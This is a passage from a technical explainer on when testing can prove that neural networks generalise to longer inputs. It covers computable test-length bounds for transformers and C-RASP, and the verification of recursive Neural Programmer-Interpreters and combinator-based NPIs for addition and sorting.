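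The limit for finite-state machines still applies to these controllers, since each has finitely many states, if a tester can feed them arbitrary sequences of observations. If two controllers agree on every sequence of up to n + m − 1 observations, they agree whatever the grid contains. This condition is stricter than necessary, because many of those sequences may never occur in a real run. For example, A and B disagree only after observing that N has stopped, which may never happen. To leave out a sequence, a tester has to prove that it cannot occur.

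### Two false controllers

A controller that fails on longer inputs can be very simple. The correct binary adder first moves right across the first number to the plus sign, staying in one state. To build the false three-digit adder described earlier, Papazov and colleagues replaced this state with four states that count the digits. If the controller reaches a fourth digit, it stops and leaves the sum as it was.

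For example, the false adder stops at the fourth step on 1111 + 1. The researchers built a false multiplier in the same way, with 38 states instead of 32. It matches the correct trace when the first number has at most five digits, the longest length used in training, and stops when it reaches a sixth. Both controllers handle second numbers of any length, so a tester who lengthened only the second number would never find the fault.

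Papazov and colleagues also tested whether training tends to produce such faults. They trained networks large enough to represent the false controllers, using six configurations for each task. To pass at a given length, a network had to choose every action correctly on ten random pairs and on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. Five of the six adders reached the maximum test length of 5,000 digits, and five of the six multipliers reached their maximum of 1,000 digits.

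This is good evidence that their training method usually avoids the two constructed faults, but it does not rule out a failure at greater lengths. The largest adders store 33 numbers of 32 bits each, so the tester can't assume that they have only 33 states. If an adder did have only 33 states, it could not count past 33 digits in this way, and a single long test would exclude the fault.

### Which programs have a computable limit?

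Chen and colleagues prove a general rule that covers both finite-state machines and more powerful programs. It applies to any class of programs with a measure of size, as long as only finitely many programs are of size c or smaller for each c. An algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length from c if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs in the class give the same answers on every input.

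If a sufficient length is computable, running two programs on every input up to that length decides whether they always agree. Conversely, suppose some algorithm can decide whether two programs always agree. A tester can list all pairs of programs of size up to c, use the algorithm to discard the pairs that always agree, and search for the shortest input on which each remaining pair differs. The length of the longest of these inputs is sufficient.

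The rule excludes *context-free grammars*, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. No algorithm can decide whether two such grammars describe the same set of strings, so no computable length is enough for all of them.

Recent work on transformers mostly uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many positions so far satisfy some condition and then compare the counts. Checking whether a string contains more a's than b's takes one layer of counting. A second layer is needed to count positions that satisfy a condition based on earlier counts. C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the precision can grow slowly with input length.

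Chen and colleagues found a computable limit for all one-layer programs, proportional to T², where T measures the size of the constants in the program. They also found a limit for a restricted kind of two-layer program. This limit grows as a power of T, with an exponent that depends on the number of attention heads. The restriction excludes conditions with an added constant, such as "at most four more a's than b's".

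*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that without that restriction, no computable limit exists even for two layers. The proof turns polynomial equations into C-RASP programs. A string represents a possible solution, with the number of x's giving the value of x, and likewise for the other variables. To check that x + y = z, the program compares counts. To check that x · y = z, it requires one block of z's for every y, with as many z's in each block as there are x's. The program accepts some string exactly if the equations have a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for all equations, so none can decide whether such a program differs from one that rejects every string.

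*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives length limits for some one-layer and two-layer transformers. Yang and colleagues explain that this is not a contradiction, because those transformers can respond only gradually to small changes in their internal numbers. That seems to prevent them from running some C-RASP programs.

Transformers on real hardware also round their numbers inside attention. Yang and colleagues prove that this rounding makes it possible to compute a length beyond which testing can stop, but that length can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's. On every string shorter than that, its output matches that of a transformer that always outputs no. With 16 bits, a test therefore needs a string of at least 65,536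 symbols to distinguish the two.

| Class of programs | Sufficient test length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines with up to c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Context-free grammars | Not computable | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP | Proportional to T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Two-layer C-RASP without added constants | A power of T | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | Not computable | Yang and colleagues |
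| Transformers that round everywhere | Exponential in size | Yang and colleagues |
| Controllers with an unbounded grid | Not computable | Papazov and colleagues |

These are worst-case results, so a particular faulty network may still fail on a short input. But Yang and colleagues note that experiments also show only partial success. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 or 50 symbols sometimes remain accurate at 150 or even 500, then get worse on longer strings.

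### A few long tests or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit limit on the length of the shortest input on which two transformers disagree, provided that both round everywhere and receive no information about position. As such a transformer reads its input, it can add to its stored information but cannot remove anything. A machine that compares two of these transformers therefore never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times. This limits the length of the shortest input on which they disagree.

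The researchers give two formulas, and the smaller result applies. For a two-letter alphabet, the first gives (rL + 1)(rL + 2)/2, where L is the number of layers in the tested transformer and r is a constant that depends on the number format. This formula grows rapidly with the size of the alphabet. The second depends much less on the alphabet, but it includes the number of representable values raised to the power d + 1, where d is the size of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and heads of size 64, that term alone is about 2^1040.

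The property that makes the limit computable also prevents these transformers from computing some simple functions. A machine that computes parity has to keep switching between "even" and "odd", so no transformer of this kind can compute it on strings of every length.

If the correct function belongs to this class, random tests can also provide evidence about longer inputs. Henry and colleagues consider a transformer that errs on at most a fraction ε of random strings of up to K symbols, where K is somewhat larger than the limit multiplied by the size of the alphabet. They prove that its error rate stays below 3ε for any larger maximum length. Combined with the Rule of Three, this means that 3,000 random tests without an error support an error rate below 0.1% up to length K and below 0.3% for any larger maximum length. The result still concerns accuracy rather than perfect correctness, but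 the tester no longer has to test each length separately.

Longer random strings are also much more informative. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and the limit is 20. A random string of 20 symbols may have one chance in a million of taking the comparing machine through 20 changes of state, while a string of 40 symbols has at least an even chance. In the bound that Henry and colleagues prove for trained transformers, going from 20 to 40 symbols therefore has the same effect as using about 590,000 times as many training strings. If all the strings are shorter than the limit, the bound guarantees nothing about longer inputs, however many strings there are.

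## How does recursion turn infinitely many inputs into a finite check?

Tests on whole inputs establish so little because a network's memory can carry information across a run of any length. If the memory is cleared often enough, only finitely many sequences of steps can occur between clearings, and a tester can check them all. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter of Reed and de Freitas already clears its controller's memory whenever one program calls another. Cai and colleagues retrained it on programs that call themselves, which keeps the number of steps between clearings below a fixed limit however long the input is.

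### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) is a single network that runs many programs. In the adder, ADD handles the whole sum, ADD1 adds one column, CARRY writes a 1 in the next column's carry row, and LSHIFT moves the pointers one column to the left. To run a program, the network takes that program's *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, as an extra input. The network's weights are the same for every program.

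One step works as follows.

1. An *encoder*, a small network specific to the task, turns the observation e and the arguments a into a list of numbers s of fixed length. The arguments are three whole numbers that the calling program passes on.
2. The controller combines s with the embedding p of the current program and its own memory h from the previous step, and produces a new memory. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network.
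3. Three output networks take the new memory as input. They produce a *return probability* r, a key k for the next program, and the arguments for that program.
4. The NPI compares k with the stored keys of all its programs and calls the best match. If r has reached 0.5, the current program ends after this call.

If E is the encoder and F the controller, the new memory is

h′ = F(E(e, a), p, h),

and the return probability, the key and the next arguments all depend on h′ alone.

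When one program calls another, the NPI saves the caller's memory and embedding on a *call stack* and sets the memory to all zeros for the new program, which is called the *reset*. When the new program ends, the NPI restores the caller's memory from the stack, and the caller continues from where it stopped. That memory holds nothing about the steps inside the subprogram, so those steps can affect the caller only through its next observation.

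The NPI learns from execution traces. At every step of a trace, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct next program, arguments and decision about whether to return.

The reset does not by itself limit how long a memory lasts. In the original adder, ADD is a loop that calls ADD1 and LSHIFT for each column. A 3,000-column sum takes about 6,000 of these calls, all within one call to ADD, which gets its old memory back after each one. Reed and de Freitas's sorting program had similar loops. They trained it on arrays of up to 20 numbers and it could sort much longer ones, but starting at a length of about 60, its pointers took the wrong number of steps across the array. They suspected a problem with counting.

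### Programs that call themselves

Cai and colleagues kept the design of the network and rewrote the traces. In their version, ADD adds one column, moves the pointers, and then calls ADD again to deal with the rest of the sum. For a sum with three columns, the two versions of ADD make these calls:

| Version | Steps within one call to ADD |
|---|---|
| Loop | ADD1, LSHIFT, ADD1, LSHIFT, ADD1, LSHIFT |
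| Recursive | ADD1, LSHIFT, ADD |

Each call to the recursive ADD takes three steps however long the input is, unlike the loop, which gets longer with the input. The new call to ADD starts with an empty memory, so the controller has no record of how many columns it has added. It stops when it finds no digits under its pointers, and Cai and colleagues added an eleventh symbol to the ten digits so that it could detect the end of a number. The new call is the last step of the old one, so the NPI can drop the old call from the stack, which keeps the stack from growing with the length of the sum.

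Every loop has to be made recursive. Bubble sort sweeps repeatedly through an array, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It has one loop over the sweeps, one over the pairs within a sweep, and one that moves the pointers back to the start. Cai and colleagues also trained a version in which only the loop over sweeps was recursive. In that version, a single sweep still takes more steps on a longer array, and after training on arrays of two numbers, the network sorted only 10% of arrays of four.

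The other two tasks were quicksort and topological sort. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, moves the elements no larger than the pivot to its left, and then calls itself on each part. Topological sort orders the vertices of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards. In the traces, four of its subprograms are recursive.

Cai and colleagues' proof requires the network's memory to be reset regularly. Recursion is a convenient way to do this in an NPI, which resets only at calls, but a loop that cleared its memory after each round would also work. Their results therefore support a narrower conclusion than their claim that recursion is essential for neural programs to generalise. Papazov and colleagues proved some of their extracted controllers correct without recursion.

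### The claim that the tests establish

Call the observation, the current program and its arguments at one step the *step input*. The *step output* is the decision whether to return, together with the next program and its arguments. Since every call starts with an empty memory, a step output depends only on the step inputs since that call began. If no call lasts more than K steps and there are m possible step inputs, the controller can meet at most

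m + m² + … + m^K

different sequences, for inputs of every length together.

Let P be the correct program, M the trained network, and V the set of all step-input sequences that occur within single calls when P runs on valid inputs. Cai and colleagues state their theorem as

for every i in V, M(i) ⇓ P(i),

where the arrow means that M, given the sequence i, evaluates to the same step output as P. The theorem is about one particular trained network, and the tester proves it by running that network on every sequence in V.

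Perfect generalisation then follows by induction on the steps of a run. M and P start on the same input with the same program. Suppose they have agreed on every step so far. Then both runs have the same environment and call stack, and the same step inputs since the current call began. This sequence of step inputs occurs when P runs on a valid input, so it is in V, and M gives the same step output as P. The two runs therefore agree at every step, and if P always finishes with the right answer, so does M.

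Despite the reset, a network could pass a hidden count from one call to the next through the arguments or the scratch pad. The check would catch this, because arguments and writing actions are among the step outputs that have to match. The memory that a caller gets back from the stack can't hold an undetected count either, because it depends only on the caller's own earlier steps, which are part of the tested sequence.

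Without recursion, the same theorem would still imply perfect generalisation, but nobody could complete the test. Each extra column makes the sequence of steps inside ADD longer, so V is infinite. The limit for finite-state machines is too large to use. The LSTM of Reed and de Freitas carries 1,024 numbers from step to step, so at 32 bits each, the sufficient test length would be around 2^32,768 symbols.

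### Finding every sequence that can occur

The possible sequences are finite in number but can be far too many to test. In the adder, each of the four pointers can be on any of 11 symbols, which allows 11⁴ = 14,641 observations and about three trillion sequences of three observations. Most of these sequences never occur in a real sum, so the tester has to work out which ones do.

Cai and colleagues start from the observations possible when the main program begins on a valid input. They apply the correct program's next action, work out what the controller might observe afterwards, and continue from there. For each subprogram, they record which observations can occur at its start and which can follow at its end, so they can continue with the caller once the subprogram returns. Whenever they find a new observation, they update the record and go through the affected programs again. V is complete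 when no new observations appear.

A small subprogram of topological sort shows how this works. The algorithm explores everything it can reach from one vertex, then moves a pointer along the list of vertices to the next unvisited one and explores from there. It colours unvisited vertices white, vertices in progress grey and finished ones black. The controller receives the colour of the vertex under the pointer, the colour of the next vertex to explore from the current one, and whether the algorithm's stack of postponed vertices is empty. Each colour can also be "invalid" if there is no such vertex, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 conceivable observations.

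If the vertex under the pointer is neither white nor invalid, the subprogram NEXT_START moves the pointer one place and calls itself. Otherwise it ends.

1. At the start, every vertex is white, so the main program begins with the pointer on white.
2. Once the exploration from that vertex is over, every vertex it reached is black and none is grey. The main program moves the pointer one place, to a vertex that is white or black or past the end of the list (invalid).
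3. NEXT_START can therefore begin with white, black or invalid. From black, it moves the pointer once and again finds white, black or invalid. The tester has all three on the list already.
4. NEXT_START can only end on white or invalid, and the main program then calls itself. It has not started on invalid before, so the tester adds this case and follows it. The main program simply stops, and nothing new appears.

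During NEXT_START the other two observations stay the same, because there is nothing left to explore and the stack is empty. Only three of the 32 observations can occur, and they form six sequences: white, black or invalid alone, and black followed by any of the three. In the version with a loop, one call could include any number of black observations in a row.

This analysis requires a person to reason about parts of the environment that the controller does not observe. In step 2, for example, the tester has to prove that no grey vertices remain. Cai and colleagues did this by hand and left automating it to future work. The proof of perfect generalisation depends on this reasoning being correct, so anyone relying on the certificate has to trust that V is complete.

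If V is too small, a real run can contain a sequence that nobody tested, and the network may get it wrong despite passing the whole check. If V is too large, it may include situations that no problem input produces and for which the correct program has no defined next step. The tester can reach these only by feeding them to the controller directly, and the controller could then fail the check even if it is right on every valid input. Making V too large takes extra work and may lead the tester to reject a good network, but a bad network can be certified only if V is too small.

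### Asking an oracle

The tester can also collect sequences by running the correct program on many inputs. Cai and colleagues mention this option, but it might miss a rare sequence, just as random tests can miss a rare failure. To rule that out, the tester has to check every pair of observations that can occur in neighbouring steps, which is much the same work as constructing V directly.

A follow-up paper, *Learning What to Learn in a Neural Program*, automates the construction by querying an *oracle*, which supplies the correct program's next step on request. The tester therefore needs to know little about the program's internal workings. In the example above, a tester could ask what to do when the pointer is on black, learn that the next action is to move it, and then ask about each colour that might come next. The queries end because each call is short and the observations are few.

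A tester can use an oracle of this kind instead of reading the program's code, but still needs to know what each action can do to the environment. For example, the oracle's answer "move the pointer" does not rule out that the next vertex is grey.

The follow-up paper also uses the resulting set, V, for training. A network trained on all of V does not have to generalise from some step sequences to others, so verifying it means checking that it makes no errors on its training data.

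### From step sequences to problem inputs

Once V is known, the tester looks for a set of problems, called the *verification set*, whose runs together contain every sequence in V. The tester runs the network on each problem and compares its complete trace with the correct one. Cai and colleagues worked out the problems analytically for addition, and generated random arrays or graphs for the other tasks until the runs covered V. All four trained networks passed.

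| Task | Training traces | Largest training problem | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6 | 7 vertices | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | 5 elements | 1 array of 10 elements |
| Bubble sort, changed encoder | 3 | 7 elements | 1 array of 10 elements |

A single array, 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7, can certify a quicksort program. The controller receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current element is at most the pivot, and sorting this array produces every combination and sequence of answers that can occur. The algorithm takes the last element as the pivot, so the first round puts six smaller numbers to the left of the 7 and three 8s to its right. When it later sorts the three 8s, every element is less than or equal to the pivot, so the part to the right of the pivot is empty. When it sorts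 2, 1, 2, 0, the pivot is 0 and no other element is less than or equal to it, so the left part is empty.

For addition, the verification set is about a hundred times larger than the training set. The network therefore learned the right response to many step sequences that were not in the training set. It could have failed on any of them, so the check was needed to show that it had not.

### Accuracy with and without recursion

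Cai and colleagues also trained recursive and looping programs on the same problems, then compared them on random ones. The table gives some of their results, with 30 random problems for each size. For bubble sort, they trained on arrays of at most two elements and used the original encoder. For topological sort, they trained on a single graph with five vertices.

| Task | Size | With loops | With recursion |
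|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 30 | 3.33% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 70 | 0% | 100% |

The looping quicksort's score of 3.33% on 30 problems means that it sorted one array correctly. By the Rule of Three, solving all 30 problems only supports an error rate below about 10% for inputs of that size. The random tests are strong evidence that the looping programs fail on long inputs. They are only weak evidence that the recursive programs never fail, which is proved by checking the verification set.

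The comparison also favours recursion because the training problems were so small. A looping bubble sort trained only on arrays of two elements has never had to continue a sweep past the first pair. With the changed encoder and training arrays of six and seven elements, the looping version sorted 86.7% of arrays of length 7, 6.7% at length 8 and none at length 9. Reed and de Freitas trained theirs on 1,216 examples of up to 20 elements, and it handled far longer arrays. More data evidently helps a looping version work on longer arrays, though theirs also failed once the arrays were long enough.

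On the other two tasks, the looping programs were about as accurate as the recursive ones when they had enough examples. With 200 training traces, both kinds of adder were right at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, and with six training graphs, both kinds of topological sort worked on graphs of up to 120 vertices. But only the recursive programs could be proved correct. Recursion also reduced the training data needed. After training on just five single-digit sums, the recursive adder could add long numbers made of the same digit pairs, while the looping adder could not.

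### Where the traces come from

To train on traces, someone must first write out the full algorithm. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) calls this an important limitation of the NPI, though it agrees that recursive NPIs are well suited to verification. It also notes that an earlier attempt to learn simple recursive NPIs from rewards alone failed using a standard reinforcement learning method.

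One likely reason is that many different traces can lead to the right answer. Song's *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis* gives figures for a network that learns to parse simple formulas made of additions and multiplications. A formula of three symbols, such as x + y, has at least 1,572 different shortest traces that end in the right answer, and a formula of seven symbols has more than seven billion. Many of these traces use steps that would not work on other formulas, so a network that learns only from answers can easily settle on a wrong procedure.

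The check also depends on having a correct program P, because V and the expected step outputs both come from it. For adding and sorting, there is no practical reason to train a network instead of running P, and these tasks serve to show that a proof is possible. The method could be useful where a network must combine a known procedure with something nobody can program by hand, such as reading the digits from a photograph. But Cai and colleagues point out that with images or speech, the number of cases may be too large to test, or infinite.

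Newer work tries to prove automatically that a trained network is equivalent to its target program. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) reports 140 attempts to learn various programs, of which 108 produced networks that made no errors in validation or testing. An automatic checker proved 96 of these networks equivalent to the target on all permitted inputs and reached no verdict on the other 12. In all, 26 of the 140 attempts ended without a verdict, each because of a kind of formula the checker does not support. As with V, whether a proof succeeds depends partly on how simple the network's behaviour is to describe, and a network may be correct even if no one can prove it.

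### Why addition takes 20,181 sums

A single column has only 200 cases, and 200 tests were enough for a network that receives one column at a time. The recursive adder receives more than one column within a single call. LSHIFT moves the four pointers one after another, so partway through, some are on the old column and some are on the new one. In 57 + 68, the controller first observes the digits 7 and 8, then 5 and 8, and then 5 and 6. The middle pair has one digit from each column. The sequence of steps inside LSHIFT therefore depends on both columns. So does the sequence inside ADD, which handles one column and observes the next before it calls itself.

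The tester therefore has to cover every possible transition between neighbouring columns. The right-hand column has 100 possible digit pairs and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which together determine the carry into the left-hand column. The left-hand column has another 100 possible digit pairs, so there are 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 transitions. This matches the total that Cai and colleagues give without a breakdown.

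In the remaining cases, the next column is blank because the number has ended. With an incoming carry of 0, the last column may also be the only one, so both its digits can be anything from 0 to 9, which gives 100 cases. An incoming carry of 1 must come from a column to the right, so the last column holds the leading digits of longer numbers. Those digits cannot be 0, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 cases. The total is 20,181.

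The number of sums could be much smaller. Every column has 100 possible next columns and 100 possible previous ones, so by Euler's theorem a tester can again chain all 20,000 transitions into one sum, this time with 20,001 digits. Each sum has only one leading column, so the other 180 endings each need their own sum, but these sums can have one or two digits. These 181 sums would contain the same transitions as the 20,181. The number of distinct step sequences is therefore a better measure of how much a verification set tests than the number of problems in it.

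The count also depends on two restrictions on the inputs. Cai and colleagues assume that the two numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, so their certificate doesn't cover 96 + 125, the sum from the first section. They note that both restrictions can be removed and that allowing leading zeros would only slightly enlarge the verification set.

### Comparisons instead of digits

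In the original bubble sort, the controller receives the two numbers under its pointers, just as the adder receives digits. Each pointer can be on one of 11 symbols, and a yes-or-no value indicates whether the sweeps are finished, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 conceivable observations. Cai and colleagues found that this made V unnecessarily large and the verification set much harder to construct.

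They therefore changed the encoder to supply only the answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the first number is at most the second, whether each of the two pointers is inside the array, and whether the program has made enough sweeps. This leaves at most 16 observations, and a single array of ten elements covers every sequence of them that can occur. Because the controller no longer receives the numbers, the same certificate covers arrays of any items that can be put in order, including numbers larger than 9.

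Quicksort needed a similar change. An earlier version had no action for moving one pointer directly to another's position, so it required more subprograms and observations. It sorted random arrays just as well, but its complexity made V harder to work out, so Cai and colleagues simplified the algorithm. Song later concluded more generally that a program's architecture affects both how well it generalises and how easily people can prove things about it.

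The smaller check proves less about the network. With the changed encoder, ordinary code compares the two numbers, counts the sweeps and detects the ends of the array, and the certificate assumes that this code is correct. Under that assumption, the test on the single array proves that the network swaps elements, moves pointers, calls subprograms and stops at the right times. It doesn't show whether a network could also learn to make the comparisons. A later design addresses this by training small detectors for them and testing each detector separately.

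## Why did separate detectors cut the bubble-sort check from 2,078 inputs to 123?

When Cai and colleagues certified bubble sort with a single array, ordinary code compared the numbers, and they assumed that this code was correct. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) instead uses small trained networks called *detectors* for these comparisons. Each detector outputs yes or no for one condition in the environment, such as whether one element is larger than another. A tester can check each detector separately from the network that chooses the next action. According to Xiao and colleagues, certifying bubble sort takes 2,078 test inputs with a recursive NPI and 123 with their design.

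The number of inputs to check falls because the network that chooses the actions now receives only a single bit from a detector instead of the numbers in the array. But Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at either figure, and the size of the drop depends heavily on what counts as a test input.

### Four program templates

Adding two numbers and making one pass of bubble sort both repeat a step until the input runs out. An NPI has to learn this pattern separately for each program. Xiao and colleagues designed the Combinatory Neural Programmer-Interpreter (CNPI), which learns it once, as a program template with blanks. They call this kind of template a *combinator*, a term from functional programming. The CNPI has four combinators, each with one blank for a detector and three (a1, a2 and a3) for other programs.

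| Combinator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Runs a1, a2 and a3 in order |
| Condition | If the detector answers yes, runs a1 and a2. Otherwise runs a3 |
| Linear recursion | If the detector answers yes, runs a1, a2 and then itself again. Otherwise runs a3 and ends |
| Tree recursion | If the detector answers yes, runs a1, uses a2 to put smaller problems on a stack, runs itself on each of them, and finishes with a3 |

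An *applier* is a one-line program that fills the blanks. It names a combinator, a detector and the programs that go into a1, a2 and a3. Those programs can be appliers too, so a programmer can build large programs out of small ones.

The *core*, a small LSTM, carries out only the combinators. At each step it scores every blank, and the program in the highest-scoring blank runs next. A table called a *frame* records which program is in each blank. The core of a CNPI chooses among at most nine options (the three blanks, the combinator itself and some built-in helpers), however many programs there are, while the controller in the original NPI has to choose among all the programs it has learned.

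### One pass of bubble sort

A single pass of bubble sort needs three appliers. P1 and P2 are pointers to neighbouring elements of the array.

- COMPSWAP is a condition. Its detector asks whether the element at P1 is larger than the element at P2. The blank a1 contains the action that swaps them, and the other two blanks contain an action that does nothing.
- RSHIFT is a sequence that moves P1 and then P2 one place to the right.
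- BSTEP is a linear recursion. Its detector asks whether P2 is still inside the array, a1 contains COMPSWAP and a2 contains RSHIFT.

The table below shows the steps for the array 5, 2, 9, with P1 on the 5 and P2 on the 2. It leaves out the steps inside RSHIFT, where the core runs the two moves in order.

| Running | Detector's question | Answer | Core's choice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
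| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | Yes | a1 | COMPSWAP starts |
| COMPSWAP | Is 5 larger than 2? | Yes | a1 | The array becomes 2, 5, 9 |
| COMPSWAP | Is 2 larger than 5? | No | a2 | Nothing |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | Yes | a2 | RSHIFT moves the pointers to 5 and 9 |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | Yes | Itself | BSTEP's combinator starts again |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | Yes | a1 | COMPSWAP starts |
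| COMPSWAP | Is 5 larger than 9? | No | a3 | Nothing |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | Yes | a2 | RSHIFT moves P2 past the end |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | No | Itself | BSTEP's combinator starts again |
| BSTEP | Is P2 inside the array? | No | a3 | Nothing, and the pass ends |

The detectors receive the array elements but don't influence which program goes into which blank. The core receives only the detectors' answers, so it would make the same choices for 9, 4, 10 as for 5, 2, 9. The algorithm is in the appliers.

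The core receives a new answer at every step, and the answer can change during a call. After the swap, for example, the first element is no longer the larger one, but the core must still continue with a2 because the answer was yes when the call began. A correct core therefore acts on the first answer in each call and ignores the later ones.

### Why a tester can check the core on its own

In the original NPI, the encoder passes a list of numbers to the controller, and the two are trained together. The controller may respond differently to "5 and 2" and "9 and 4", even though both pairs need a swap, so a correct response to one pair doesn't show that it will respond correctly to the other. Replacing the list with a single number between 0 and 1 would not solve this, because the controller could still respond differently to 0.93 and 0.71.

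The CNPI rounds the detector's output before the core receives it. If f(e) is the detector's output for the observation e, and β is a fixed threshold, the core receives

c = 1 if f(e) ≥ β, and c = 0 otherwise.

Every detector, for every task, therefore gives the core one of the same two inputs, so a tester can feed these bits to the core without a detector. The detectors are also easy to test separately. They have no memory, so a detector's answer depends only on the current observation, and one test of each observation is enough.

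The core does have a memory, but each call to a combinator starts it afresh. The memory begins as the combinator's own embedding, where the original NPI used zeros. The core's choices therefore depend only on which combinator it is running and which bits it has received since the call began. No call takes more than five steps, so few sequences are possible:

- Sequence allows one, because its detector is a dummy that always gives the same bit.
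- Condition allows three. A call that begins with "no" ends after one step, and a call that begins with "yes" has a second step, where the bit can be either.
- Linear recursion allows five, because a call that begins with "yes" has two further steps.
- Tree recursion and the built-in helper that works through its stack allow at most 27 between them.

The published pseudo-code allows at most 36 sequences. Xiao and colleagues trained and verified the core on 11 traces but do not list them, so it is unclear whether the 11 include every bit change that can happen mid-call. A tester who wanted to be certain could run all 36 sequences with almost no effort.

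### How the proof works

Even if the core always chooses the right blank, the wrong program could still run if the CNPI misread the applier. An applier's embedding consists of five keys joined end to end:

p = k(combinator) | k(detector) | k(a1) | k(a2) | k(a3).

Each key is a copy of the key stored in memory for that program or detector. A fixed piece of code, the *parser*, splits the embedding into its five keys. It then compares each key with all the stored keys of the right kind and selects the stored key with the largest dot product.

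Xiao and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that the parser always selects correctly if every key has length 1. The dot product of two such keys is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the keys are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so the right key always has the largest dot product. This can fail if the keys have different lengths. With the keys (1, 0) and (2, 1), looking up (1, 0) gives a dot product of 1 for the right key and 2 for the wrong one.

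Theorem 1 states that a CNPI whose core and detectors have passed their tests correctly carries out every program that appliers can build from these parts, on inputs of any size. The proof is by induction on how the program is built.

1. The smallest programs are single actions, such as moving a pointer. Ordinary code performs them, and the proof takes their correctness for granted.
2. Now take an applier whose blanks contain programs that the CNPI already carries out correctly. By the lemma, the parser finds the right combinator, detector and programs. The detector gives the right bit at every step, so the core chooses the right blank at every step. Each chosen program then runs correctly by assumption, and so the whole program does too.

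Recursion needs extra care because a combinator that calls itself uses a program that the induction has not yet covered. Xiao and colleagues briefly note that the core also makes these calls at the right time. The full argument is a second induction, over the steps of a run, like the one for the recursive NPI.

The theorem proves that the network does what the appliers specify, but not that the appliers specify a sorting algorithm. If a programmer gave COMPSWAP a detector for whether the first element is smaller, the core and all the detectors could pass every test, and the network would reliably sort arrays into descending order. Someone therefore also has to prove that the appliers are correct, as with the reference program in Cai and colleagues' check. This is an ordinary proof about a short, readable program.

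Xiao and colleagues add a proposition that appliers can express any recursive program. They support it with a procedure for converting programs but give no formal proof. A certificate for a particular program, such as bubble sort, does not depend on this proposition.

### What needs testing, and how often

| Part | What it decides | How often it needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Core, with its combinators | Which blank to run next | Once, before any task |
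| Detectors | Whether a condition holds | Once for each condition |
| Appliers | Which programs and detector fill the blanks | Never, because of Lemma 1 |
| Parser, frames, call stack and single actions | How to carry out each choice | Never, because they are trusted parts |

Several programs can share one detector, so a detector that recognises the end of an array needs only one check, even if ten programs use it. A recursive NPI, by contrast, needs new tests of its programs and encoder for every task.

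### Where 2,078 and 123 might come from

The published bubble-sort program has the same number of parts that Xiao and colleagues give. Its six subprograms are COMPSWAP, RSHIFT, BSTEP, one that moves the pointers back to the left, one that prepares the next pass, and the main program. One of its four detectors makes the comparison, and the other three each check whether a pointer has reached the end of the array. The third pointer, P3, counts the passes by moving one place per pass.

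The figure of 2,078 probably refers to the original encoder, which gives the controller the numbers themselves. The pseudo-code shows why this needs so many tests. During one call to BSTEP, the controller first receives two numbers x and y. It receives them again in sorted order after COMPSWAP, and then it receives the larger one together with the next element z. With digits from 0 to 9, and with z possibly being the end marker, this makes

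10 × 10 × 11 = 1,100

different sequences for BSTEP alone, which is more than half of 2,078. In the CNPI, the core receives only two different sequences in these 1,100 cases: "yes, yes, yes" if there is another element and "yes, yes, no" if there isn't. The digits matter only to the detectors. The comparison needs a test for each of the 100 pairs of digits, and the end detector needs one for each of the 11 symbols. The 1,100 sequences thus shrink to 111 tests.

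At least two simple counts give exactly 123, and both are reconstructions.

- There are 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of symbols, counting the end marker. Running all of them tests the comparison and the end detectors for P1 and P2 together. Two more cases test whether the passes are finished.
- There are 90 pairs of unequal digits for the comparison. Each of the three end detectors needs 11 tests, which adds 33.

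Both counts fit, so neither match is good evidence of what Xiao and colleagues counted. The difference matters because the 90 pairs leave out some cases that the comparison detector has to get right. They would not distinguish "greater" from "greater or equal", which is harmless when sorting digits because swapping two equal digits changes nothing. They also omit the end marker, which could break the sort. In the published program, P1 moves left until it reaches the marker in front of the first element, so the next pass begins by comparing the marker with the first number. A detector that passed all 90 tests could still classify the marker as larger, and the program would then swap the marker into the array.

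Xiao and colleagues also present the two figures only as the number of tests each design would need, and they do not report running either set. Most of their experiments assume that the detectors already work, because training one is an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem. They did train the comparison detector, using rewards, but do not report testing it on every pair. They therefore showed that a certificate for bubble sort could be small, whereas Cai and colleagues ran their checks on trained networks.

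### Why one array was enough for Cai and colleagues

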